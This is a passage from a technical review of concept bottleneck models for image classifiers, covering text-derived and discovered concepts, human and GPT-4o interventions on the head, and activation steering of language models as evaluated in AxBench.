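Text concepts gave higher accuracy than labelled ones, at 83.3% against 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% against 52.0% on CIFAR-100. But this doesn't show that the text directions are better, because the text lists were also longer than the labelled set of 170 concepts, and a head with more inputs can usually predict more accurately.

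Both versions fell short of the original network, which scored 88.8% and 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid with a second component, the residual, which reads the raw activations:

$$\text{class scores} = g\big(s(x)\big) + r\big(f(x)\big)$$

The head *g* is trained first, then fixed while *r* is trained to make up for what the concepts miss. With text concepts, this raised accuracy to 87.4% and 69.1%. The drawback is that an intervention on a concept changes only *g* and leaves in place whatever *r* has learned about the same property.

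### Copying CLIP's scores into another backbone

Oikarinen and colleagues removed the restriction to CLIP backbones. In their label-free CBM, CLIP scores every training image against every concept, and a new layer on top of any backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. CLIP is not needed after training.

For concept *i*, let *p* be the list of CLIP similarities across all the training images, and *q* the list of outputs from the new layer for the same images. Both lists are first standardised, which means shifting and scaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training then maximises

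$$\text{sim}(p, q) = \frac{p^3 \cdot q^3}{\lVert p^3\rVert\,\lVert q^3\rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. This is the cosine similarity between two lists of scores, so the backbone's activations never have to be in the same space as CLIP's vectors. Cubing puts the emphasis on images that clearly show the concept. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27, and one a single standard deviation above it counts as 1.

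To test the measure, Oikarinen and colleagues used it to name the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose true names they knew. On ImageNet validation images, it named 87% of the units correctly, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity. After training, they drop any concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45, then fit a sparse head with 25 to 35 concepts per class.

Accuracy fell from 76.1% in the original network to 72.0% in the resulting model on ImageNet, and from 76.7% to 74.3% on CUB. The CUB backbone had already learned to identify the 200 species, so the text was needed only for the concept layer.

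### One photograph, from similarity to class score

Suppose CLIP's vectors have only three numbers, and a photograph of a bird gives (0.6, 0, 0.8). The vector for "yellow belly" is (0, 0.96, 0.28) and the one for "black crown" is (0.28, 0.96, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

- yellow belly: 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224
- black crown: 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168

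In a post-hoc CBM with text concepts, these similarities are the concept scores, and the head takes them directly as input. If the head computes species A's score as 3 × yellow + 1 × crown and species B's as 2 × crown, A gets 0.84 and B gets about 0.34, so the model predicts A.

A label-free CBM uses the same similarities only as training targets. Suppose the similarity to "yellow belly" averages 0.2 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.012. This photograph's similarity is then two standard deviations above the mean, so training pushes the concept layer towards a high output for it.

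After training, the layer computes each concept score from the backbone's activations. If the photograph's activations are (2, 1) and the layer's weights for "yellow belly" are (0.5, 0.5), the raw output is 1.5. Standardising it with a training mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 gives (1.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1.5. Suppose the standardised score for "black crown" is −0.5. With the same head, A scores 3 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 4 and B scores −1, so the prediction is again A.

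The two models would need different corrections. In the post-hoc CBM, a birdwatcher who wants to say "the belly is yellow" can't sensibly enter 1, because that would mean a perfect match between photograph and phrase, far above the 0.224 of a typical good match in this example. In the label-free CBM, a score of 0 means the concept is as present as in the average training image. If a concept is clearly present in 10% of the training images and absent from the rest, "absent" is about −0.33 and "present" is 3, so 0 is a reasonable approximation of "absent". If it is present in half of them, the two values are −1 and 1, and 0 is halfway between them.

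### LaBo's head

LaBo also uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores, so it too needs CLIP as the backbone. It learns only the head, where the score for class *y* is

$$\sum_c \sigma(W)_{y,c}\,\big(x \cdot t_c\big)$$

Here *x* is CLIP's vector for the image, *t* is its vector for phrase *c*, and σ is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive. Before training, Yang and colleagues give each phrase a higher weight for the class that GPT-3 wrote it to describe. GPT-3 therefore provides both the concept set and a first estimate of the head's weights.

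Using text in place of concept labels helps most when there are few training images. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over the 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone. With all the training data, the ordinary classifier did better, averaging 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%. LaBo's advantage depends on the form of the head as well as the phrases, since removing the softmax cut one-image accuracy from 63.0% to 52.7%. On flowers, where many of GPT-3's phrases weren't visual, LaBo did worse than the ordinary classifier even with one image per class.

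With positive weights, no concept can count against a class. If someone corrects a concept by raising the score for "yellow belly", the score of every species rises, and the predicted species changes only if the weights differ enough between species.

### Labels from an object detector

CLIP gives one similarity for the whole image and doesn't point to where the concept is. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, used Grounding DINO instead, an object detector that takes a phrase and returns boxes around the matching parts of the image, each with a confidence value. The surrogate label for concept *j* in image *i* is

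$$o_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a box for concept } j \text{ has confidence above } 0.15 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A concept layer then learns to predict these yes-or-no labels from the activations of any backbone, and a sparse head predicts the class. To create extra training examples, the method crops an image to one of its boxes and labels the crop with that box's concept alone. It also drops any phrase for which the detector never finds a box, which removes non-visual concepts such as "loud music".

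For each image, the detector looks only for the phrases that the language model wrote for that image's class. A bird with a yellow belly gets a 0 for "yellow belly" if the list for its species doesn't mention the belly. The labels therefore depend partly on the class, and the concept layer may learn some of that dependence. On CUB, the detector also reported many attributes that were absent, though it found nearly all of those that were present.

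Srivastava and colleagues compared methods with the head limited to an average of five concepts per class, few enough for a person to check. VLG-CBM scored 75.8% on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, while the label-free CBM scored 53.5% and 60.3%. The limit disadvantages the label-free CBM, whose head normally uses 25 to 35 concepts per class. But a concept layer with random weights, which represents no meaningful concepts, scored 68.9% on CUB under the same limit. High accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts on its list.

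The length of the list also affects how much work an intervention takes. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without the limit and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions on CUB and 81% of LaBo's. A person who checked only the top five concepts in these models would miss much of what determines the prediction.

### New sources of labels since 2025

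The 2022 and 2023 papers all warned about specialist subjects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for clinical terms such as "blue whitish veils", and Oikarinen and colleagues advised using human concept labels for medical data when such labels are available. Later work has replaced the general-purpose models with newer or more specialised ones.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the label-free recipe to a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) dataset with no concept labels. GPT-4o generates the concepts, and filters like those of Oikarinen and colleagues remove the long, redundant and rarely matched ones. CXR-CLIP, a CLIP-style model pretrained on medical images, then scores each X-ray against each remaining concept.

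The method turns these scores into yes-or-no labels with 2-means clustering, which splits numbers into two groups so that each number is close to its group's average. For example, similarities of 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.33 would become three "absent" labels and two "present" ones. A doctor can then correct a concept by marking it present or absent, whereas raw similarities have no clear scale for corrections. However, the clustering always produces two groups, even if the scores have no natural gap between them.

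Another option is to ask a VLM whether a statement about the image is true. Debole and colleagues list this and similarity scores as standard ways to get surrogate labels, but warn that the VLM's answers can be erratic. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that consistent mistakes, such as always reporting sky and clouds together, do the most damage because random mistakes can cancel out in training. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites a 2025 version of this approach for continual learning, where a model learns new tasks one after another.

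Some models use a caption as the bottleneck instead of a fixed concept list. They describe the image in words, then classify it from the description alone. In principle, a person could correct such a model by editing the caption. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) notes that researchers generally consider these models less accurate than ordinary classifiers because the caption loses information. It therefore combines a caption-based model with a classifier that works from the image.

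### Pruning a misleading concept

All four original methods let a person intervene, but their main experiments mostly measure accuracy. The interventions tested are nearly always weight edits.

| Method | Source of the concept set | Concept score for a new image | Backbone | Interventions in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM with text concepts | ConceptNet | Projection on CLIP's vector for the phrase | CLIP only | Weight edits |
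| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | Layer trained to match CLIP's similarities | Any | Five weight edits, one correction |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | Similarity to CLIP's vector for the phrase | CLIP only | None |
| VLG-CBM | Language model | Layer trained on the detector's labels | Any | None |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the largest test, training models on misleading data from MetaShift, a dataset that sorts photographs by what else is in the picture. In one scenario every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and none of the test photographs did. A head trained on such data can learn to treat "dog" as evidence for "table".

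The simplest edit is pruning, which zeroes the weight from "dog" to "table". This also lowers the total weight for "table", which puts that class at a disadvantage, so a second version scales up the remaining positive weights to restore the total. If "table" had weights of 3 for dog, 2 for legs and 1 for wood, pruning would leave 2 and 1, and rescaling would double them to 4 and 2.

Over ten scenarios, pruning alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning the model on images from the test conditions raised it to 85.9%, so pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without new data. However, the researchers knew in advance which concept to remove. The concepts also came from labelled images, so the results support editing a bottleneck but not building one from text.

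The second experiment used text concepts from ConceptNet, with CLIP as the backbone. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning researchers or practitioners, worked through nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune, without knowing what was wrong with the training data or how accurate the model was. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

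| Experiment | Model | Unedited | Edited | Fine-tuned on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept, labelled images | Without residual | 65.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Known concept, labelled images | With residual | 65.7% | 71.3% | 86.1% |
| Volunteers' choice, text concepts | Without residual | 62.0% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Volunteers' choice, text concepts | With residual | 64.2% | 73.6% | 85.6% |

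The first two rows show pruning with rescaling. In the last two, the accuracy is for the affected class.

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the scenarios, and 8 improved it in every one. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.4%, so the volunteers' choice of concepts mattered. Their results came close to the 74.0% reached by a program that used test data to choose the most helpful concepts to prune.

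This is good evidence that people can use the names of text-derived concepts to find a fault in a head. It doesn't show whether the edits caused new mistakes on other classes, because the score covers only the affected class. The residual substantially reduced the benefit of editing in the first experiment, as one would expect if *r* still held information about dogs, but barely changed it in the second.

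### Repairing an ImageNet model by hand

Oikarinen and colleagues inspected their ImageNet model's mistakes and sorted them by cause. Some came from wrong or ambiguous labels in ImageNet. In others, the concept scores looked right but the head gave them the wrong weights, which calls for a weight edit. For example, they corrected a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper" by raising the weight of "a green color" for "grasshopper" and lowering it for "cricket" by the same amount.

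Five such edits helped. Together they changed 10 of the head's 4.5 million weights, fixed 38 predictions on the validation images and broke 17. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, a gain of 21 images out of 50,000, though the whole gain fell within ten classes that had 500 images between them. Since these are the edits that turned out well, the result shows that useful edits exist, but not how often an edit would help if its effect weren't known in advance.

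When a concept score is wrong, correcting it can fix the prediction. In the paper's example, the model labelled a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because its score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". Zero is the average score in the training data, which was probably close enough to "absent" here because few ImageNet classes involve hats.

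One successful correction is little evidence of how often others would work. The editing results don't answer this either, because pruning "dog" helps as long as its score is higher on average for images with dogs, while a correction has to work for one particular image. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested corrections on pretrained networks in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* and reported larger gains than with ordinary CBMs. But their concepts came from human-annotated datasets, so the result doesn't carry over to concepts derived from text.

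Oikarinen and colleagues had no concept to correct or reweight for some mistakes. For instance, telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to describe in words. To add a concept for such a pattern, someone would have to find a phrase for it and then retrain both the concept layer and the head.

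## How can concepts be found without naming them first?

The methods in the last section all start from a list of phrases, but the backbone's activations may not contain the properties on that list. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* notes that language models have proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. A list can also omit something the network relies on, as with the two species of snake. Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) say in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* that the quality and completeness of the list significantly affect how well a CBM performs.

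*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) extracts recurring patterns from a pretrained network's activations, and people then work out what the patterns mean, so nobody has to guess beforehand what the network has learned. This could also turn up concepts that people don't have yet. Researchers have extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

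### Discovery as matrix factorisation

Take *n* images and write the backbone's activations for each image as one row of a matrix *A*. Most discovery methods approximate *A* by a product of two other matrices:

$$A \approx U C^\top$$

Each column of *C* is a concept, represented as a direction in the activations. Each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one image. The columns of *C* form a dictionary, so this method is called dictionary learning. It searches for the *U* and *C* that minimise the squared difference between *A* and the product, which requires no labels.

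For example, suppose three photographs have three activations each, and we look for two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&3\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first concept is the direction (1, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1). The first photograph contains two units of the first concept, the second contains three units of the second, and the third contains one unit of each. The factorisation gives only these numbers. A person looking at the photographs might notice that the birds in one and three both have yellow bellies, and that the birds in two and three both have black crowns.

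Following earlier work, Schrodi and colleagues explain that four common methods fit this equation but place different constraints on *U* and *C*.

| Method | Constraint | Consequence for one image |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of *U* has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | It has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of *C* have length 1 and are at right angles | It can have negative amounts of a concept |
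| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | *U* and *C* have no negative entries | Its concepts only add to each other |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An encoder computes *U* from *A*, and most of *U* is zero | It has a few concepts out of many |

The factorisation above satisfies the constraint for NMF. K-means with two clusters groups photographs one and three, because their activations are closest, and their shared concept is the average, (1.5, 0.5, 2). This loses the black crown in the third photograph. PCA, applied without subtracting the mean, fits the matrix perfectly with the directions (0.25, 0.55, 0.80) and (0.78, −0.60, 0.17). Neither is the yellow belly or the black crown, because PCA's directions must be at right angles and those two aren't. The second is roughly "more yellow belly and less black crown", which would be awkward for a birdwatcher to correct.

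### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

An SAE learns its dictionary by compressing each image's activations into a short list of active features and then rebuilding them. If *a* is the list of activations for one image, the SAE computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

where the *W*s and *b*s are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *h* is that image's row of *U*, and the rows of *W_D* are the dictionary. Training minimises

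$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the entries of *h*, so a feature that barely reduces the error stays at zero. In the example above, an encoder that copies the first two activations would produce the right *U*.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the backbone has activations. This is useful because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have activations. Once trained, the encoder computes a new image's features in one pass. SAEs first became popular for studying language models, and people also use SAE features to steer those models.

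### A bottleneck made of discovered concepts

Schrodi and colleagues built a CBM on a frozen backbone with concepts from NMF. They call it an unsupervised CBM, although the head still learns from class labels. A concept's score for a new image is the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the concept's direction. A person sees each concept as a few image crops that score highly on it.

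These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so with 3,000 concepts nearly all of them would have some effect on the prediction. The model therefore passes the scores through a gate before they reach a sparse linear head:

$$\pi(x) = \max\big(0,\; s(x) - o\big)$$

Here *s* is the list of scores and *o* is the list of learned thresholds, one for each concept. If three concepts score 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 and each threshold is 0.15, the head receives 0.35, 0.05 and 0. A penalty on the gate's output keeps most concepts at zero, and the ones that remain depend on the image. During training, the researchers also switched off concepts at random, because early models had relied too heavily on a single concept.

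In the preprint, this model reached 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet using 21 concepts per image. In the published version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025), Schrodi, Schur and colleagues report 79.1% for the same kind of gate, but with 48 concepts. They prefer a different gate, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. The table shows their published results, where "used" counts every concept that affects the score of at least one class.

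| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Concepts used per image | CUB accuracy | Concepts used per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | – | 76.7% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1% | 4,238 | 74.4% | 212 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8% | 3,019 | 75.4% | 662 |
| Unsupervised CBM without gate | 79.8% | 3,000 | 75.2% | 200 |
| Unsupervised CBM with TopK gate | 79.3% | 42 | 75.0% | 64 |

(The label-free CBM scores higher here than in its own paper because the backbone is a better one.)

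Most of the brevity comes from the sparse head. For the predicted class alone, Schrodi and colleagues found that five concepts account for 95% of the score with the TopK gate, compared with about nine without it. The difference between 42 concepts and 4,238 overstates the gate's usefulness to a reader, because most of those 4,238 concepts affect only classes that nobody is considering for that image.

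The gate also makes accuracy a better test of the concepts. With many active concepts, random directions can work nearly as well as meaningful ones. When Schrodi and colleagues lowered the number of concepts that TopK keeps, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with the discovered ones. This is evidence that the dictionary captures something about the backbone, though not that a person would recognise what it captures.

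In a small user study, ten volunteers with a machine learning background each compared 20 explanations from the unsupervised CBM with explanations from the label-free CBM. They preferred the unsupervised CBM in about two-thirds of cases and the label-free CBM in about 15%. To keep the comparison fair, both explanations came with pictures and short descriptions. But a person can find an explanation easier to follow without knowing what value a concept should have.

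### Letting GPT-4o edit the head

The interventions in both versions of the paper are weight edits. The researchers gave GPT-4o a misclassified image, the five concepts that contributed most to the wrong class and to the right one, and the head's weights for them. They asked it to change the weights so that the image would be classified correctly and other predictions would stay the same.

GPT-4o's suggestions were often too strong and caused new mistakes, so the researchers multiplied each suggested change by a factor between 0 and 1. In the preprint, they chose the factor using the test images, so the result is a best case rather than a realistic one. In the published version, they chose it using the training images.

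The published version shows three edits. In one, raising the weight of a single concept made the model correctly classify a flamingo it had labeled a goose. Test accuracy was 79.322% before the edits. It stayed the same after one edit and rose to 79.326% and 79.328% after the other two, a gain of two or three images out of 50,000. Like the five edits to the label-free CBM, these are examples that worked, and nobody in the study corrected a concept score.

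### Matching directions to words

Someone can name a discovered concept by looking at the images that activate it most, but this takes too long for thousands of concepts. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) automated the naming for CLIP in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors for a large set of web images. They then named each direction in the SAE's dictionary after the word with the closest CLIP text vector, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words.

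The text vectors from the previous section are (0, 0.96, 0.28) for "yellow belly" and (0.28, 0.96, 0) for "black crown". If the SAE finds the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6), that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "yellow belly" and 0.77 with "black crown", so it is named "yellow belly". If the vocabulary contained only single words, the nearest match might be just "yellow".

The SAE and the names don't depend on the task. Rao and colleagues used the same bottleneck for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a dataset of scenes, and trained only a new sparse head each time. In a user study, SAE features were more consistent than CLIP's own activations: the top images for a feature more often had something recognisable in common. The method names every feature, however poor the best match, but features whose direction was further from any word were less consistent and had less accurate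 names.

This matters most in specialist subjects. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* includes examples of this method's output on other datasets. For a photograph of a bridegroom, the top concept was "bridal", which is reasonable. For a great grey shrike, the top five were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and the model predicted a different bird. For a melanoma, the top five included "ted" and "magnesium", and a dermatologist can't say whether "magnesium" is present in a photograph of a mole.

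### The Mechanistic CBM pipeline

Mechanistic CBM works with any backbone and uses a multimodal language model, one that accepts images as well as text, to name what the SAE finds. It has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the backbone's activations for the training images, and remove features that are rarely or never active.
2. For each remaining feature, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the ten inactive images are chosen to look similar to the active ones. GPT-4.1 then writes a short description, which may not be a class name. Merge features with nearly identical descriptions.
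3. Ask GPT-4.1 whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the feature.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, with the backbone frozen, and then a sparse linear head.

The final model doesn't contain the SAE. The researchers could have used the SAE's features directly as concept scores, as Rao and colleagues do, but they regard a feature's name as "only a hypothesis" about what it responds to. If GPT-4.1 names a feature "black mask across eyes" but the feature responds to any dark head, the SAE's score would be misleading. The new layer instead learns from images that GPT-4.1 has labelled as showing a black mask or not, so its score should fit the name better if the labels are right. But the new concept may differ from the one the SAE found, so it is less certain that the backbone encodes it.

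### Accuracy at matched sparsity

To compare models fairly, the researchers limit how many concepts a prediction depends on, which they measure with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they add up the sizes of the concepts' contributions to the class score and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the total. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10. The largest two reach only 9 and the third brings the sum to 9.6, so the count is three. NCC is the average of these counts.

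The table gives accuracy with NCC set to 5. ISIC 2018 is a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven classes.

| Model | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, labels independent of class | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP backbone | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
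| Discover-then-Name, smaller CLIP backbone | 38.2% | 35.4% | 46.7% |

In a modified version of VLG-CBM, the object detector looks for every concept in every image. This prevents its labels from revealing the class, but it would have taken about 300 days on a graphics processor for ImageNet.

Mechanistic CBM scores highest on all three datasets. On ImageNet, it beats the label-free CBM by ten percentage points, but the lead shrinks when the limit on concepts is looser. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts, Mechanistic CBM scores 73.6% on ImageNet and the label-free CBM scores 69.1%. The Discover-then-Name models have a different backbone from the others, so their low scores may partly reflect how well CLIP's activations suit the task.

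*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also reports a test on CUB that makes it harder to credit the lead to discovery alone. The researchers replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. The real concepts performed better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but there was little difference from about 10 upwards.

Repeating the whole process with an open model, InternVL3.5, in place of GPT-4.1 lowered accuracy at an NCC of 5 only slightly on CUB, to 71.4%, but on ImageNet it fell to 56.8%, below the label-free CBM. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer descriptions, so more features were merged, and the number of ImageNet concepts dropped from 2,648 to 1,768. The SAE features were the same both times, and only the quality of the language model's descriptions and labels changed.

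Concepts can also be discovered for text. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a small language model to build concept labels for text classifiers and keeps adding important concepts to the bottleneck until the set is complete.

### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

Different dictionaries can reproduce the same activations equally well, so a good fit doesn't establish that a discovered dictionary is a fact about the network. PCA and NMF both fit the first example perfectly, but with different directions. NMF has only one solution there, apart from changes of scale and order, because one photograph shows only a yellow belly and another only a black crown. Real collections may not contain such images, so NMF may have more than one solution for them.

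Suppose instead that every bird in the collection has both properties, and the activations are (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 6). The old directions, (1, 0, 1) for the belly and (0, 1, 1) for the crown, still fit exactly, with amounts of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) also fit exactly, with amounts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither solution has any negative numbers. In the second solution, each direction mixes the two properties, with one being "mostly yellow belly with some black crown" and the other the reverse.

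Preferring sparsity doesn't help here. The original directions need six non-zero amounts and the mixtures need only four, so a method that minimises the number of active concepts would select the mixtures.

The choice of directions matters for corrections. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at the third photograph and decides that the belly isn't yellow. With the original directions, setting the first concept to zero leaves (0, 3, 3), which is only a black crown. With the mixtures, it leaves (1, 2, 3), which keeps a third of the yellow belly and removes a third of the black crown.

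Finding the right dictionary therefore requires assumptions as well as a good fit, for instance about which properties occur separately. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that discovered concepts may not have the intended meaning, and suggest using methods that are guaranteed to find the true concepts under certain conditions. In practice, researchers rely on judgement. For Mechanistic CBM, no single combination of SAE settings worked on every dataset. For ImageNet, the SAE had four times as many features as the backbone had activations, while for CUB it had the same number and for ISIC 2018 a quarter as many. The researchers chose settings by checking several measures and looking at what activated a sample of features.

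Even a dictionary that fits well has some entries that mix unrelated things. Schrodi and colleagues looked at the top image crops for 100 random ImageNet concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts were mixed in this way.

### Correcting a discovered concept

*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023) was an early attempt to support corrections without concept labels. ACEM cuts the images of each class into segments and uses k-means to group segments with similar activations in a pretrained network. It then merges similar groups across classes. Each group becomes an unnamed concept, defined by a centre and a radius, and an image has the concept if one of its segments falls within that radius. ACEM uses these labels to train a concept embedding model, which has a vector for each concept.

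On a task of adding two handwritten digits, ACEM was 94.7% accurate, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary network and 95.3% for a concept embedding model trained on true concept labels. On CUB, the three scored 76%, 77% and 80%. But on the digit task, an ordinary CBM trained on the same discovered concepts reached only 73.5%, so much of ACEM's accuracy seems to come from the extra information its vectors can hold rather than from information about whether each concept is present.

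Jain says that users can correct ACEM's concepts but doesn't report testing this. In one of his examples, a concept that ACEM found for the black-footed albatross, a seabird, was apparently water in the background. If the bird were photographed on land, a user who truthfully marked "water" as absent could make the right answer less likely.

The evidence for Mechanistic CBM is a single correction. The model classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, because it had wrongly given a high score to the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. A dermatologist could make this sort of correction because the description is specific and refers to something visible.

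Many discovered concepts don't have such a description. One of the preprint's prompts to GPT-4o is about an electric ray that the model had classified as a stingray. The concepts it lists include "blue dotted ray skin", "sand ground" and one described only by a question mark. That concept was among the five with the largest effect on the stingray score, but nobody could tell whether its value was right.

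A plausible but wrong name may be worse, because it can lead users to make a wrong correction. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a concept from the concept's nine top crops, and it answered "motorcycle racing". The crops also included a baseball player and a cyclist, so the researchers suspect that the concept is really safety equipment. A user who saw "motorcycle racing" listed for a photograph of a baseball catcher would naturally set it to zero, which would remove correct evidence.

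## How are concepts changed inside language and vision-language models?

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers, such as bird species. Language models write text instead, and some VLMs write text about an image. People can change concepts in these models too, for instance to make a chatbot bring up or avoid a topic. Researchers call this steering when they do it by editing the model's activations.

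### Success without a right answer

When a birdwatcher corrects "yellow belly", the new value is either right or wrong, and so is the species the model then predicts. But a language model steered to mention baseball in a poem could write many acceptable poems, so there is no single right answer from which to compute a prediction loss. Intervenability, as Laguna and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't apply. Steering succeeds if the concept appears (or disappears) and the rest of the output is still sound.

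The second condition matters because steering can easily ruin a response. A model pushed too hard towards baseball might write "baseball" over and over, whatever the question. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, therefore have a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it relates to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

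$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. Output that endlessly repeats "baseball" might get ratings of 2, 0 and 0 and would then score 0, as does any output with a zero rating.

### Adding, removing and clamping a direction

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer produces a list of activations *h* for every token. Steering changes these lists at a chosen layer, and later layers use the changed lists. Since each new token depends on the earlier ones, the effects can build up over a long response.

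Let *w* be a direction of length 1 that represents the concept. The simplest operation adds it, with a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

To remove a concept, one can project the direction out, which subtracts whatever part of *h* lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

With an SAE, one can also clamp a feature, which means setting its activation *z* to a chosen value α:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,w$$

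Here *w* is the feature's direction in the SAE's dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes clamping in more steps: compute all the features, overwrite one, rebuild the activations, and add back the part of *h* that the SAE failed to rebuild. Without the last step, steering would also erase that part. The rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of directions, so everything cancels out except the change to that one feature, which leaves the formula above.

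For example, if *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (1, 2), then *h*·*w* = 2.2. Adding *w* to *h* with a strength of 3 gives (2.8, 4.4). Projecting *w* out of *h* gives (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to *w*. If the SAE feature has an activation of 2 on this token, clamping it to 5 adds 3*w*, the same as the addition. On a token where the feature's activation is 0, clamping it to 5 adds 5*w*, while the addition still adds 3*w*.

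Clamping is the most like a correction, because it sets the concept to a given value, whatever its original value. Projecting a concept out also sets its value, to zero, but as with the scores of a label-free CBM, zero doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent.

None of these operations changes the model's weights. However, adding the same vector to every token has the same effect as changing a constant in that layer. Like a weight edit, it affects every input while it is on, but the user can switch it off for the next request.

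### A direction from a written description

A written description of a concept is enough to produce a direction if another language model can write examples of the concept. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini a description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and ask it to respond to 72 instructions in a way that includes the concept. The model they want to steer then responds normally to 72 other instructions, and these responses serve as the examples without the concept.

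They run all the responses through the model and record the activations at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

They then scale *w* to length 1. This method is called difference-in-means. If the activations with the concept are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and those without it are (1, 1) and (1, 3), the averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference is (3, 0). In the examples with the concept, the second activation varies as much as the first, but it takes the same values in both groups, so it cancels out.

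The direction also includes any other difference between the two groups of responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote one group and the model being steered wrote the other, so the direction may partly represent a difference in writing style. Having the same model write both groups would reduce this risk.

The procedure needs no human concept labels. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or under one cent for a concept's whole training set. Unlike an SAE, the procedure lets the user choose the concept, and the user can add another later without retraining anything.

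### The AxBench comparison

AxBench tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about it. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public list of automatically generated names for SAE features. The list should favour SAEs, since every concept on it supposedly has its own feature.

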